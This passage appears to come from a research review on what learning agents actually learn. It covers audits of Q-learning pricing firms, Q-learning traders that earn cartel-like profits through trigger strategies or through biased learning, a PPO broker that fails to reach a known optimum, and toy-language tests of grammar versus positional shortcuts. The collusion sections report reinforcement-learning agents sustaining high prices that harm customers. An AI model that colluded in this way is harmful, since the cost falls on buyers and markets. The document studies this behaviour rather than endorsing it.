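The result also depends on the firms no longer learning. When Calvano and colleagues re-paired their own firms and let them keep learning, profit gains fell from 85% to about 20% and then partly recovered, over tens of thousands of periods. They described the coordination as "almost completely pair-specific", which agrees with the audit. Separating firms that have learned to charge high prices may therefore lower prices only temporarily.

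In another test, each firm faced a scripted rival that charged a high price until the firm undercut it and then charged the competitive price forever. Of the 2,048 firms, 77% undercut this rival within four periods and never returned to cooperation. With learning turned off, the firms couldn't discover that a new rival would respond this way, so the test shows only that their existing rules did not keep them from triggering the permanent price cut.

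The firms' tables were large enough to hold a punishment strategy. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso filled two by hand, one with a rule that punishes a rival for as long as it undercuts and the other with a rule that punishes forever, and both worked as intended. The trained firms' tables looked disorderly away from the usual prices. As random exploration fades, the firms visit most states rarely or never, so many entries are based on little or no experience.

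### The best deviation

The audit also calculated whether undercutting is profitable, and its result for the single forced price cut agreed with that of Calvano and colleagues. The cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, with an average gain of 0.035 in the period of the cut and a discounted loss of 0.208 afterwards.

A firm that wanted to exploit its rival wouldn't have to go back to its old strategy after one period, however. Because the rival is frozen, its table tells us exactly which price it will charge in each of the 225 states. A standard method called dynamic programming can then find the most profitable plan, including every later response. It solves

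$$V(s)=\max_{a}\big[\pi(a,b(s))+\delta\,V(a,b(s))\big],$$

where $b(s)$ is the rival's price in state $s$ and the next state is the pair of prices just charged. On average, this *exact best response* earned 17.5% more than the firm's learned strategy. Only 124 of the 2,048 firms were already playing a best response, and in only one pair were both doing so.

These price wars therefore made a brief undercut unprofitable, but the high prices would still not have been stable between firms that optimize. Most of the firms had missed a better strategy, so by Calvano and colleagues' own standard, much of the result looks more like a failure to learn than collusion.

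Calvano and colleagues reported that in about half of their sessions the firms were in equilibrium at the prices they charged, meaning that neither could gain by changing its strategy. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso do not dispute this figure. In their reading, the earlier procedure checked whether a firm could gain by changing one price and then continuing as before, and only in states that the firms reached. A longer plan can pass through other states, where the firm's own rule is poor. If the earlier check did allow for such plans, the two results would be hard to reconcile, and the difference would have to come from how the firms were trained.

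How the agents are trained makes some difference. The main audit trained them for 2 million periods and regularly restarted the market from random prices. In five pairs trained without restarts until their strategies stabilized, as in the original study, the best response still gained 10.4%. That is less than in the main audit, although five pairs are too few for a precise estimate. The audit's results do not contradict the finding that the prices are high and would harm customers.

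A better learning algorithm may come closer to real collusion. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, used soft actor-critic, a neural network method that can choose any price in a range instead of one of 15 set prices. When it learns about one price, it adjusts its estimates for similar prices. It could reach collusive prices within about 50,000 periods, compared with about a million for Q-learning. In 36% of cases, learned punishments made a one-period deviation unprofitable. In the rest, the gain from deviating was typically only hundredths of a percent.

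These firms seem to have optimized much better than the Q-learning firms, but the figures cover only one-period deviations. Passing such a test is weak evidence of equilibrium, since 92% of the audit's pairs passed and only one was in equilibrium. A neural network that chooses from a continuous range has no table of 225 states to solve exactly, so finding the best response to it would require an approximation. Even 50,000 periods would take almost six years if firms changed prices once an hour.

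### Two routes to the same trading profit

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso looked for a single explanation for all their pairs. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) found in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* that agents can reach similar profits in two ways, depending on how noisy the market is.

In each period of their simulated market, a new asset has a random value $v$ with a known average $\bar v$. Two speculators learn $v$ exactly before they trade. Noise traders buy or sell a random amount $u$, and a market maker, who sees only the total of all these orders, sets a price of roughly

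$$p=\bar v+\lambda(x_1+x_2+u),$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the speculators' orders and $\lambda$ is the effect of each unit on the price. A third group of investors buys more when the price is below $\bar v$ and less when it is above, without trying to find out what the asset is really worth.

A speculator earns $(v-p)x$. If the asset is worth more than average, both speculators want to buy, but their purchases raise the price and reduce the profit on every unit. The researchers derived the best orders for competing speculators and for a cartel. The table gives their profits without noise traders, in units where $v-\bar v=1$ and $\lambda=1$.

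| Behaviour | Order | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Each competing speculator | 0.333 | 0.111 |
| Each member of a cartel | 0.250 | 0.125 |
| Member who secretly buys more | 0.375 | 0.141 |
| The betrayed partner | 0.250 | 0.094 |

The speculators in the simulation used Q-learning. They knew the asset's current and previous values and its previous price, but not each other's orders. They could each earn 12.5% more as a cartel than as competitors, but either could gain by betraying the other. With little noise, they earned about 75% of that extra profit.

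The speculators sustained collusion with *price-trigger strategies*. They traded cautiously as long as the last price was close to what cautious trading would produce, and aggressively when it was too far away. This works only if the price is informative. If the noise traders' orders are large, a speculator can't tell from an unexpected price whether the other speculator traded aggressively. Dou and colleagues proved that rational speculators cannot sustain collusion this way when there is too much noise, or when too few investors ignore information about the asset's value.

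The Q-learning speculators still made collusive profits in very noisy markets because of a flaw in how they learned. When an aggressive order happens to lose a lot of money, its estimated value falls and the speculator stops choosing it, so the estimate stays too low. If the same order happens to make a lot of money, the speculator keeps choosing it until the estimate comes down to a realistic level. Bad luck therefore has a more lasting effect than good luck. The effect is strongest for large orders, because the noise traders contribute $-\lambda u x$ to a speculator's profit, so doubling the order doubles the random part. Dou and colleagues call this *over-pruning bias*. It leads both speculators to trade cautiously, as a cartel would, although neither is responding to the other.

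Their profits alone do not reveal which mechanism is at work, but the speculators respond differently when the researchers interfere with the market:

| Change | Little noise | Much noise |
|---|---|---|
| An unusual random order moves the price sharply | Both trade aggressively in the next period | No response |
| One speculator is forced to trade aggressively once | Both trade aggressively in the next period, and both lose | It returns to its old orders, and the other does not react |
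| Speculators care more about future profit | Collusive profit rises | Little effect |
| The noise increases | Collusive profit falls | Collusive profit rises |

In the market with little noise, the speculators also ignored very small price shocks and responded about equally strongly to all larger ones, as a trigger rule predicts. When the researchers prevented the speculators from seeing the previous price, the extra profit disappeared, so the speculators needed to see that price to collude. The researchers could not have learned this from the responses to shocks alone.

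None of these tests is as strict as calculating the exact best response. Dou and colleagues report that no small change of strategy was profitable, so the outcome was approximately an equilibrium. They acknowledge that it does not meet all the conditions of the theoretical equilibrium. The pricing firms also looked close to equilibrium when researchers considered only simple deviations.

Changing the learning algorithm changes the outcome, which strengthens the case for over-pruning. A lower learning rate averages over more past trades, so a single unlucky one matters less. In the noisy market, the collusive profit fell with the learning rate and stayed high only if the rate was not very close to zero. A speculator with a low learning rate could also take advantage of one with a high rate. The cautious speculators in the noisy market therefore had the same goal as the others but had learned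 the wrong law, because they misjudged what aggressive trading would earn.

### A correct reward and a known solution

The cautious speculators made more money because they learned badly. More often, an agent that fails to learn does badly, and a known solution can help researchers find out why. *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough* (Wong and Campajola, 2026) studies a broker who fills clients' orders and then trades in the open market to get rid of the resulting inventory. Trading quickly is expensive, but trading slowly exposes the broker to price changes. One client has private information about where the price is going, and the others trade at random.

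Earlier work by Cartea, Jaimungal and Sánchez-Betancourt had solved this game. The broker's best trading speed at time $t$ is

$$\nu^\star=P_{11}Q^B+P_{12}Q^I+P_{13}Y+g_1\alpha+g_2\xi,$$

where $Q^B$ and $Q^I$ are the inventories of the broker and the informed client, $Y$ is the effect of past trading on the price, $\alpha$ is the client's private signal, and $\xi$ is the random clients' current order flow. The weights depend only on the time. The broker's expected loss from trading at other speeds is a weighted sum of the squared differences from this rule, so the researchers can trace a poor result to individual decisions.

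The broker was trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, for 4 million steps and with five seeds. When the random clients did not trade, a standard network came close to the known rule, with a typical error of 5.5 on trading speeds that could range from −100 to 100. When the clients did trade, the agents failed badly, even if they could observe every variable in the rule.

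| Controller, with random clients | Average payoff | Typical error in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Known rule | 0.130 | 0 |
| PPO, sees everything | −7.06 | 20.4 |
| PPO with memory, sees everything | −39.2 | 31.3 |
| Known rule with estimates of the hidden variables | 0.130 | 0.7 |
| PPO, some variables hidden | −21.7 | 24.8 |
| PPO with memory, some variables hidden | −24.1 | 26.6 |

Wong and Campajola ruled out several explanations. They checked that their reward matched the broker's true payoff and that dividing time into steps made almost no difference to the best rule. The broker's observations were also sufficient, since a controller that estimated the informed client's hidden inventory and signal from past trades did almost as well as the known rule.

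They also trained the same kind of network to copy the correct speeds directly. Its typical error was 2.3, and it remained accurate when it controlled the broker, but they did this only without the random clients. The clients' random order flow adds only one more term to the rule, so the network could probably represent the full solution too, but the experiment does not prove it.

The most likely problem is that the agent could not distinguish good actions from bad ones. PPO trains a critic to estimate future payoff. For each of 120 situations, the researchers chose two trading speeds 20 units apart and ran repeated simulations to estimate which was better. The critic's estimates favored the same speed in 51.7% of cases, about what chance would produce. Its estimates distinguished good situations from bad ones, but not the better action from the worse one in the same situation.

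Giving the agent more immediate feedback did not reliably help. The researchers used the known solution to add a term to the reward, so that each action's expected reward depended directly on how far it was from the best action. The added term did not change the ranking of policies. The average payoff rose by 1.57 (95% interval −5.00 to 8.14), but it improved for only three of the five seeds. The new reward was noisier from step to step, which may have offset some of the benefit.

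The critic's near-random rankings make it more plausible that the broker failed to learn than that it was pursuing some other goal, such as holding a large inventory. Its trades alone could suggest another goal, and Wong and Campajola did not test whether one would explain them. The broker had not become competent in the situation it trained in, so strictly speaking this is neither a capability failure nor goal misgeneralization. Both terms describe an agent in a new situation.

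### When the formula stops being the answer

PPO does find the known solution in a simpler trading problem. Cheridito, Dupret and Wu (2025), in *ABIDES-MARL*, trained an agent to buy 1,000 shares over 20 periods. Buying many at once pushes up the price, while waiting incurs a penalty on the shares still to be bought. If each share bought raises the current price by a fixed amount $\lambda$ and $\phi$ sets the size of the penalty, the best policy is to buy a share $\theta_n$ of what remains in period $n$, where in the version they tested

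$$\theta_n=1-\frac{\lambda}{2\mu_{n+1}},\qquad \mu_n=\lambda+\phi-\frac{\lambda^2}{4\mu_{n+1}},\qquad \mu_{20}=\lambda+\phi,$$

and the agent buys everything that is left in the last period.

Without a penalty, these equations give 50 shares in every period. With $\lambda=2$ and $\phi=0.01$, the values used in the experiment, they give about 99 shares in the first period and 28 in the last. After 1,000 training episodes, the agent's purchases closely matched this schedule.

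Both this market and the broker's contain random orders, but the best buying schedule does not depend on them, while the broker has to respond to them. The broker also makes 5,000 decisions per episode instead of 20, so each decision has a much smaller effect on the total payoff. These differences probably explain much of why the same algorithm succeeded in one market and failed in the other, although no experiment has varied them separately.

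Cheridito and colleagues then replaced the fixed price effect with market makers that learned to set prices, and added a trader who knew the asset's value. Schedules calculated from the formula often did badly in this new market. In one set-up, the market makers had to use linear pricing rules and the opening price was below the asset's value. Buying on the formula's schedule there cost on average 95% more than the opening price, compared with 71% more for buying equal amounts in every period.

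The formula was still correct for the market it described, but the market makers' prices now depended on how the agent traded. The agent that trained alongside the market makers also did poorly in several set-ups, apparently because they had learned to exploit it. Whether an agent matched the old schedule therefore no longer showed whether it had learned successfully.

The researchers also checked whether prices moved towards the asset's value, as economic theory predicts for a related market without the buyer. With 20 market makers restricted to linear rules, the gap between the price and the value halved in about two to four periods. When the traders could use any rule their networks could represent, the gap in one set-up took an estimated 145 periods to halve, far longer than the 20 periods of trading. Prices often drifted to the lowest level the simulation allowed. The theoretical solution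 assumed linear rules and no such limit, so it did not describe what more flexible agents would do.

The researchers had no formula for the new market, so they estimated the best response by freezing the other traders and training a new buyer against them. When the market makers used linear rules and there was no penalty for waiting, in three of four set-ups the new buyer paid more than a buyer that bought equal amounts. It therefore probably fell short of the best response. The same problem made estimated regret unreliable in the game with keys and chests.

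## Do models trained on toy languages learn the grammar or a rule about position?

The grammar of a toy language stays fixed, whereas the best strategy in a simulated market can change as the other traders learn. Researchers can therefore test hundreds of models on the same choice between two rules. Thomas McCoy, Robert Frank and Tal Linzen developed the standard test in 2018, building on earlier work. They trained neural networks to turn English statements into questions. Every verb in their small language has an auxiliary (*do*, *does*, *don't* or *doesn't*), and the network has to move one of them to the front.

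The intended rule is to move the main verb's auxiliary, and the shortcut is to move the first auxiliary in the sentence. The two rules give different results only when a relative clause comes before the main verb.

| | Training question | Test question |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | The zebra does chase the newts that don't sing. | The zebra that doesn't sing does chase the newts. |
| Move the main auxiliary | Does the zebra chase the newts that don't sing? | Does the zebra that doesn't sing chase the newts? |
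| Move the first auxiliary | Does the zebra chase the newts that don't sing? | Doesn't the zebra that sing does chase the newts? |

To follow the intended rule, a network has to treat "the zebra that doesn't sing" as one phrase, while the shortcut needs only word order. Children follow the intended rule from an early age, although they probably hear few sentences that would rule out the shortcut. The linguist Noam Chomsky concluded that people are born expecting language to group words into phrases. His critics think children can learn this from ordinary sentences.

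*Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) uses 100,000 training examples. Half are statements paired with their questions, and both rules fit all of these pairs. In the other half, the model only has to copy a statement, and some of these statements have a relative clause before the main verb. The training data therefore includes such statements, but no questions made from them. The score is the share of test questions that begin with the right auxiliary, so a model that always follows the shortcut gets 0%.

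### Predicting the whole sentence

In early experiments, transformers usually learned a rule about position instead of the grammar. In 2023, Murty and colleagues found that a transformer could switch to the grammar if training continued long after it had mastered the training examples. Ahuja and colleagues attribute the conflicting results to what the networks were trained to predict.

The researchers compared five training objectives. In language modelling, the network learns to predict every word of the statement and the question, while in sequence-to-sequence training it learns to predict only the words of the question. Nearly all the networks did almost perfectly on new sentences of the same kind as the training sentences, but only those trained with language modelling did well on the test sentences in all five grammar tasks. They averaged about 75% on question formation over five seeds.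 An older type of recurrent network also learned the intended rule with language modelling but not with sequence-to-sequence training.

A likely reason is that predicting a statement requires some knowledge of grammar. After "The zebra that does chase the newts", the next word can be *does* but not *do*, because the subject is the singular *zebra*. A network that has learned to find the subject can use the same skill to form questions. But predicting the statement is not necessary. When training scored only the output but otherwise matched language modelling, three of five 12-layer networks were still perfect.

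### Copied statements affect the questions

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, kept the training questions the same, changed only the copied statements, and trained each version with 50 seeds. No network learned the intended rule when there were no copied statements, or only ones without a relative clause before the main verb. But when every copied statement had a clause between the subject and the main verb, the networks strongly favoured the intended rule.

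Copying moves no auxiliary, so none of these statements contradicts the shortcut. They affect the outcome because predicting some of them requires the network to connect words that are further apart. In "the zebra does chase the newts", the auxiliary comes right after its subject, so a network can choose it by looking one word back. That doesn't work when a clause separates the two. In Kawata and colleagues' work, the model also learned induction heads rather than a shortcut that made no mistakes in training, but there the variety was in the task's own examples.

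Qin and colleagues then varied the number of sentence structures among the copied statements, always using 50,000 statements with a clause before the main verb. With fewer than five structures, the networks applied the intended rule to structures they had seen but not to new ones. With 5 to 20, their test accuracy swung up and down during training. With 50 or more, they reliably learned the intended rule.

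When 99% of the copied statements had no clause before the main verb, more variety in the remaining 1% made the networks settle on the shortcut, so variety did not in itself favour the intended rule.

### When the average describes no model

In Qin and colleagues' experiments with different mixtures of copied statements, every run with stable test accuracy ended at either 0% or 100%. These runs all had perfect accuracy on sentences like those in training.

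Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained 80 networks with different random seeds in each setting. When the share of copied statements with a clause before the main verb reached 10%, average test accuracy jumped from near 0% to about 80%. But some networks stayed at 0%, while most of the others scored between 80% and 100%. Even when all the copied statements had such a clause, some networks ended up using the shortcut.

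The number of layers mattered too. With 90% of these statements, three-layer networks formed one cluster around 70%, while most six-layer networks scored 100% and some scored 0%. If 56 of 80 six-layer networks had learned the intended rule and 24 the shortcut, their average would also be 70%, although none of them would score near 70%. Ahuja and colleagues' average of 75% needs the same caution, since some of their five seeds scored perfectly and others did not.

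Zhao and colleagues also found the two clusters when they measured the networks' loss, which is a continuous score, so the clusters were not an artifact of marking each answer right or wrong.

Clusters can also make progress look more sudden than it is. Zhao and colleagues trained networks of different sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, with 200 seeds per size. As the networks grew, the most common score jumped, while the share of successful runs rose more gradually. A researcher who ran only one seed at each size could get a lucky one and wrongly conclude that the skill first becomes possible at that size.

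### Two rules in one network

A network that follows one rule may still contain the parts needed for the other. Ahuja and colleagues were training a network to form questions. When it got 30% of the test sentences right, they switched off some of its attention heads, the units that gather information from earlier words, and left all other weights unchanged.

One subset of attention heads, chosen using 100 test sentences, scored 100% on the test. Another, chosen to fit the training data but fail on those 100 sentences, scored 0% on the test and still scored 100% on sentences like those in training. The same method found neither rule in networks with random weights. But choosing among 48 heads is itself a mild form of training, so the result is stronger evidence that the network could be made to follow either rule than that the whole network was using both.

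The researchers could first isolate the shortcut after about 6,000 training steps and the intended rule after about 9,000, when the whole network still scored only 5%. They could isolate both for most of the rest of training. When they added 10,000 examples that distinguish the intended rule from the shortcut to the training data, they could no longer isolate the shortcut, even after trying 128 settings of the method.

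This account does not cover every network. In networks with one head per layer, the method found neither rule on average, yet the whole networks scored about 70%.

### Which grammar is simpler?

A language model has to predict the whole sentence, and Ahuja and colleagues argue that the relevant comparison of simplicity is therefore between grammars that generate whole sentences. Comparing only the two rules might suggest that simplicity bias favours the shortcut, because "move the first auxiliary" sounds simpler than "move the main auxiliary".

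They tested this on a simpler task, choosing between *swims* and *swim* after words such as "my zebra by the yaks". The intended rule makes the verb agree with its subject, and the shortcut makes it agree with the nearest noun. The researchers wrote a grammar for each rule and scored each grammar $G$ on the training data $D$ by

$$\log p(G\mid D)=\log p(G)+\log p(D\mid G)+\text{constant}.$$

The first term, simplicity, is lower for grammars with more symbols and rules, and the second, fit, measures how well the grammar fits the data. Apart from the sign, this is the same trade-off as in Marty and colleagues' two-part code. The researchers also scored a grammar that lists the training sentences and one that lets any kind of word follow any other. Each entry below gives simplicity plus fit, and the total closest to zero is best.

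| Grammar | 120 sentence types | 12 sentence types |
|---|---|---|
| Verb agrees with subject | −367 − 639 = **−1,006** | −169 − 34 = −203 |
| Verb agrees with nearest noun | −619 − 616 = −1,235 | −190 − 30 = −220 |
| List of sentences | −4,567 − 574 = −5,141 | −281 − 30 = −311 |
| Any word after any other | −58 − 2,297 = −2,355 | −51 − 121 = **−172** |

With 120 sentence types, the intended grammar is favored because it is much shorter, with 38 rules against 63. It can describe a noun phrase once and reuse that description. Transformers trained on these data chose the right main verb almost every time. With 12 types, the grammar without word order is favored, and the transformers chose the right verb about 50% of the time, showing no preference for either rule.

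The theory fits both results, but two datasets are a weak test. Its prediction also depends on which grammars are compared. With 12 types, the intended grammar still beats the nearest-noun grammar, so a researcher who compared only those two would have wrongly expected the transformers to learn the intended rule. Marty and colleagues' theory had the same limitation, but they tested it on many more switching points.

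### Giving the network a stack

Researchers can also change the network, for example by adding a *stack*, a memory in which the last item stored is the first to come out. A stack suits nested clauses because the network can store the subject when a relative clause begins and retrieve it when the clause ends. DuSell and Cotterell (2025), in *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, added a stack to small transformers. Their most successful version could track several possible analyses of a sentence at once.

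They measured the probability that a network would get the whole question right, and the probability that it would get the first word right. The figures are averages of five runs on the test sentences.

| | Right first word | Whole question follows intended rule | Whole question follows shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain transformer | 65% | 0.5% | 11% |
| Transformer with stack | 73% | 32% | 2% |

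The plain transformer usually began the question with the right auxiliary but almost never got the whole question right. Nearly 90% of its output matched neither rule in full. First-word accuracy, which most of these experiments measure, can therefore make a network seem closer to the intended rule than it is.

The stack improved accuracy on whole questions much more than on first words, though the results varied widely between runs. When models had to change verbs from past to present tense, the stack raised the share of outputs that followed the intended rule from 15% to 42%, but 52% still followed the nearest-noun shortcut.

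### More kinds of phrase

Qin and colleagues counted the different structures of whole sentences. Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, instead count the ways of building one type of phrase and call this number *type diversity*. For example, "a cat" and "the mice" are built the same way, but "a cat on a mat" is built differently.

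The transformers translate sentences into logical formulas. In training, phrases like "a cat on a mat" appear only as objects, as in "Mary saw a cat on a mat". The test puts them in the subject position. A network could fail by learning the positional rule that "on a mat" belongs after the verb.

The researchers added new kinds of noun phrase to the training data step by step, always leaving out the combination in the test.

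| Training data | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original noun phrases | 1.7% |
| Plus phrases like "a dog eating a bone", as subjects only | 6.2% |
| The same phrases as objects too | 16.8% |
| Plus adjectives | 26.0% |
| Plus relative clauses | 55.4% |
| Plus plurals | 69.3% |
| Plus more verb tenses | 73.3% |
| Plus two invented kinds of noun phrase | 92.4% |

More data alone did not help. The first row already includes 60% more examples than the original dataset, on which accuracy was 2.1%. Extra verb tenses, which add no new noun phrases, changed accuracy by less than the variation between seeds. Each row keeps the earlier additions, so the table does not show how much any one would have helped by itself.

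Putting the "eating a bone" phrases in the object position helped more than putting them only in the subject position, even though the test was about subjects. To explain this, Moisio and colleagues propose that a network can learn that noun phrases are interchangeable when it is trained on many kinds of them in both positions.

They also made 120 versions of a small command language, keeping the amount of data about the same. With little type diversity, networks almost never used a new word or structure correctly in longer commands. With much more diversity, they did so 60% to 90% of the time. New structures were no harder than new words when words and structures were equally varied.

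Variety elsewhere in the language could make networks less accurate on new verbs. After the researchers added 90 verbs, networks handled a new verb correctly 93% of the time. This fell to 76% when the researchers also added 90 ways to build verb phrases, probably because each construction then had fewer examples.

### Parity in steps or all at once

An *automaton* reads symbols one at a time and updates its state by a fixed rule,

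$$q_t=\delta(q_{t-1},\sigma_t),$$

where $\sigma_t$ is the latest symbol and $q_t$ is the new state. A parity automaton starts at 0, flips its state whenever it reads a 1, and leaves it alone when it reads a 0. Paren's parities depended on a hidden set of positions, but here every symbol counts, and the network learns from the correct state at every position.

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, asked how a transformer with a few layers can track an automaton through 100 symbols. For parity, there are at least two ways to get the right states:

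| Symbol | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State, updated step by step | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Number of ones so far | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Remainder after dividing by 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The step-by-step method needs one sequential step per symbol, while the counting method can work in parallel and needs only one layer. Attention averages all the symbols so far, which gives the number of ones once the length is known, and the rest of the layer computes whether that number is odd.

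Liu and colleagues call the parallel method a "shortcut" because the number of sequential steps grows more slowly than the length of the input. A shortcut in this sense can be correct. For example, counting the ones and checking whether the total is odd gives the correct parity of every string. They proved that such solutions exist for every automaton with finitely many states. One general method combines the effects of neighbouring symbols in pairs, then pairs of pairs, and so on, so 100 symbols take seven rounds.

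They trained transformers on 19 automata with strings of 100 symbols. For every automaton, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy on new strings, though training was unstable. One automaton resembled Vafa and colleagues' frog on a row of lily pads. Some attention heads there identified the last time the automaton had reached either end, so the network did not have to update the position after every move.

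The counting method fails on counts outside the training data if the network has learned which numbers are odd only for the counts it was trained on. If each symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the chance of 80 or more ones in a string of 100 is about 6 in 10 billion, so a training set of a million strings will almost certainly contain none. A tester can make such counts common by making 80% of the symbols ones.

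The trained transformers became less accurate as the share of ones moved away from one half, and they did worse on counts that were rare in training. Their accuracy also fell sharply on longer strings. Randomly shifting the position numbers during training reduced this drop but did not eliminate it. An LSTM, which updates a memory after each symbol, remained perfectly accurate in all these tests. The transformers had learned only part of a parallel method that is exact in principle, so what they learned was a shortcut in the ordinary sense.

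Liu and colleagues restored perfect accuracy on these tests by having the transformer write down each state before working out the next, a method called a *scratchpad*, and by biasing its attention towards recent symbols. The network then needed only the last state and the next symbol, which works the same way at any length or mixture of symbols. However, it again needed one step per symbol. These were small transformers trained on one automaton at a time, so their failures do not show what current language models can do with parity.

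### When a prompt breaks one of the rules

The strings ab, aabb and aaabbb belong to a language with two rules: there are equally many a's and b's, and every a comes before every b. Both rules hold in every training string, so Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, test models on prompts that break one of them. The prompt bbaab, for example, already breaks the order rule, but adding one more a would make the numbers equal. They call it *rule extrapolation* when a model still follows the unbroken rule.

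The researchers tried this with six languages. The table shows how often the completed string obeyed the unbroken rule, averaged over five seeds. The figures use the highest accuracy each model reached, so they are somewhat inflated.

| Training strings | Unbroken rule | Chance | LSTM | Mamba | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start with b, even number of a's | Even number of a's | 50% | 86% | 59% | 45% |
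| All b's, then an even number of a's | Even number of a's | 50% | 100% | 96% | 7% |
| All a's, then equally many b's | Equal numbers | 15% | 38% | 30% | 66% |
| Equally many a's, b's and c's, in that order | Equal numbers | 0.3% | 7% | 10% | 19% |
| Nested brackets and parentheses | Brackets paired and nested | 13% | 54% | 64% | 98% |
| Brackets and parentheses, not necessarily nested | Brackets paired | 13% | 100% | 68% | 98% |

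The transformer did worst at keeping the number of a's even, which is another parity problem. It had not learned that rule for ordinary prompts either, obeying it 39% of the time in the first language and 16% in the second. In the first language, the LSTM obeyed the rule on 93% of ordinary prompts, yet the two models had almost the same average prediction loss (0.277 for the transformer and 0.276 for the LSTM). The rule affects only where a string may end, so mistakes there add little to the average.

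In the language of a's followed by equally many b's, the transformer first learned that the a's come before the b's, and then that their numbers must match. Mészáros and colleagues think this is because the order rule is simpler. They propose an ideal learner that continues any prompt according to the simplest explanations of its training data, but no computer could run it exactly.

The prompt bbaab already breaks one rule, and a model that goes on to break the other is not clearly wrong, because no training string shows what should follow bbaab. The researchers also chose how to divide each language into two rules, and other divisions are possible. The LSTM, Mamba and the transformer all obeyed both rules every time on ordinary prompts from the language of a's and b's, and differed only after a prompt that the grammar does not allow.

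## Which findings carry over to large pre-trained models and natural data?

The transformers in the toy-language experiments were trained only on a toy language, whereas a commercial language model has already been trained on a large amount of natural text. To find out whether a result about small models holds for large ones, researchers need a *test of transfer*, in which they test a prediction from the synthetic world in a more natural setting where they still control part of the ground truth.

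Without that control, researchers again can't tell whether a model learned the intended rule or a shortcut. But they can filter real text to remove the sentences that distinguish two rules, add their own cue to real questions, or keep the real text fixed and change what the model learns beforehand.

### Rules and similar examples

An early synthetic result about how transformers use examples in their input failed this kind of test. Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, used items with two features. Items AX and AW have one label, BW has another, and the test item is BX. The simplest rule looks only at the first feature and gives BX the same label as BW. BX is equally similar to AX and BW, so a model that instead compares it with the examples will choose each label about half the time.

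Small transformers trained on synthetic items always followed the rule if they had learned the labels during training, but relied on similarity if the labelled examples appeared only in the input.

Chan and colleagues then tested a language model with 70 billion parameters, using colour and shape words as features and nonsense words as labels. Because the model tended to go by colour even when neither feature was more informative, they measured how much more often it used a feature when that feature predicted the label. The model shifted towards whichever feature was predictive, so it was partly following a rule inferred from the examples in its input. This shift was smaller in a model with 7 billion parameters and almost absent in one with 1 billion.

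Using larger transformers did not make the models trained on synthetic data follow rules in this way, but training them on sequences that required a rule did. The preference for similarity was therefore not a fixed property of transformers. Chan and colleagues suggest that natural language has enough rule-like structure to overcome this preference in large models, but they did not test this by changing the language data.

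Later work suggests that model size is less important. *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (Mueller, Webson and colleagues, 2023) tested ten large language models on the question-formation task from the toy languages, with up to eight examples in the prompt. The examples fitted both "move the main auxiliary" and "move the first auxiliary". Most models did well on sentences like the examples, but performance varied greatly on sentences that distinguish the two rules.

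Size did not fully explain the variation. CodeLlama, which has 34 billion parameters and was trained on a lot of code, did better than the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. CodeLlama also had extra training on following instructions, so this comparison alone does not show that code made the difference. But OpenAI's code-davinci-002, which had no such training, also did better than the other GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models. All of these models are now old, so the results are better evidence about the effects of pre-training than about what current models can do.

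### Wikipedia without the telling sentences

In the toy languages, sentences with a clause between subject and verb pushed networks towards the intended rule even when those sentences were not part of the task. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) looked for a similar effect in real text. The intended rule was again that the verb agrees with its subject, and the shortcut was that it agrees with the nearest noun.

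The researchers used a parsing program to sort Wikipedia sentences in English, German, Russian and Japanese. They counted a sentence as evidence for the intended rule if it had a noun phrase between subject and verb or contained deeply nested clauses. For each language, they made one training set with no such sentences and another of the same size with many.

They trained a small language model, GPT-2, from scratch for eight passes over one of these sets, which had 50 million tokens. They then froze its transformer layers and trained the rest of the model for another eight passes on English text without the evidence. Anything the model learned about English agreement from that evidence therefore had to come from the first stage. In the test, the model had to give the grammatical sentence in each pair a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

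The table shows the results on a large set of artificial sentence pairs, averaged over three seeds. In the last column, the two training stages shared no tokens.

| First language | Score without evidence | Score with evidence | Gain in points | Gain with separate vocabularies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 56.0% | 61.5% | 5.5 | 0.8 |
| German | 52.8% | 54.5% | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Russian | 51.1% | 52.1% | 1.0 | 0.1 |
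| Japanese | 51.2% | 51.8% | 0.5 | −0.3 |

The effect went in the direction predicted from the toy languages but was far smaller. In the toy languages, the right sentences could take a network from 0% to 100%, while here they added at most 5.5 points. The tasks and training procedures differ too much for an exact comparison, but nobody could have predicted the size of this gain from the toy result.

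To separate the vocabularies, Yamaguchi and colleagues gave every token a new ID number in the second stage, so a model trained on English had to learn English again with unfamiliar tokens. Most of the gain disappeared, even though the grammar was the same. When 1,000 tokens kept their old numbers, the gain for English came back in full, at 5.8 points. The models therefore seem to have carried over knowledge tied to familiar words rather than a general expectation that sentences consist of phrases. However, the frozen layers limited how far the models could adapt, and vocabulary may matter less when the whole network can change.

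Scores near 50% are also hard to interpret. A model that ignored grammatical number would score 50%, and so would one that always made the verb agree with the nearest noun, if that noun had the same number as the subject in half the pairs.

On a smaller set of pairs from natural text, the models that started with English did 8.5 points better with the evidence than without it, while those that started with German did 2.5 points worse. A statistical analysis found a reliable effect on natural sentences only when the first language was English.

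### Brackets before English

Although Russian text does little to prepare a model for English grammar, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) found in *Between Circuits and Chomsky* that a short period of training on strings of brackets helped models learn English from less text. They call this *pre-pretraining*.

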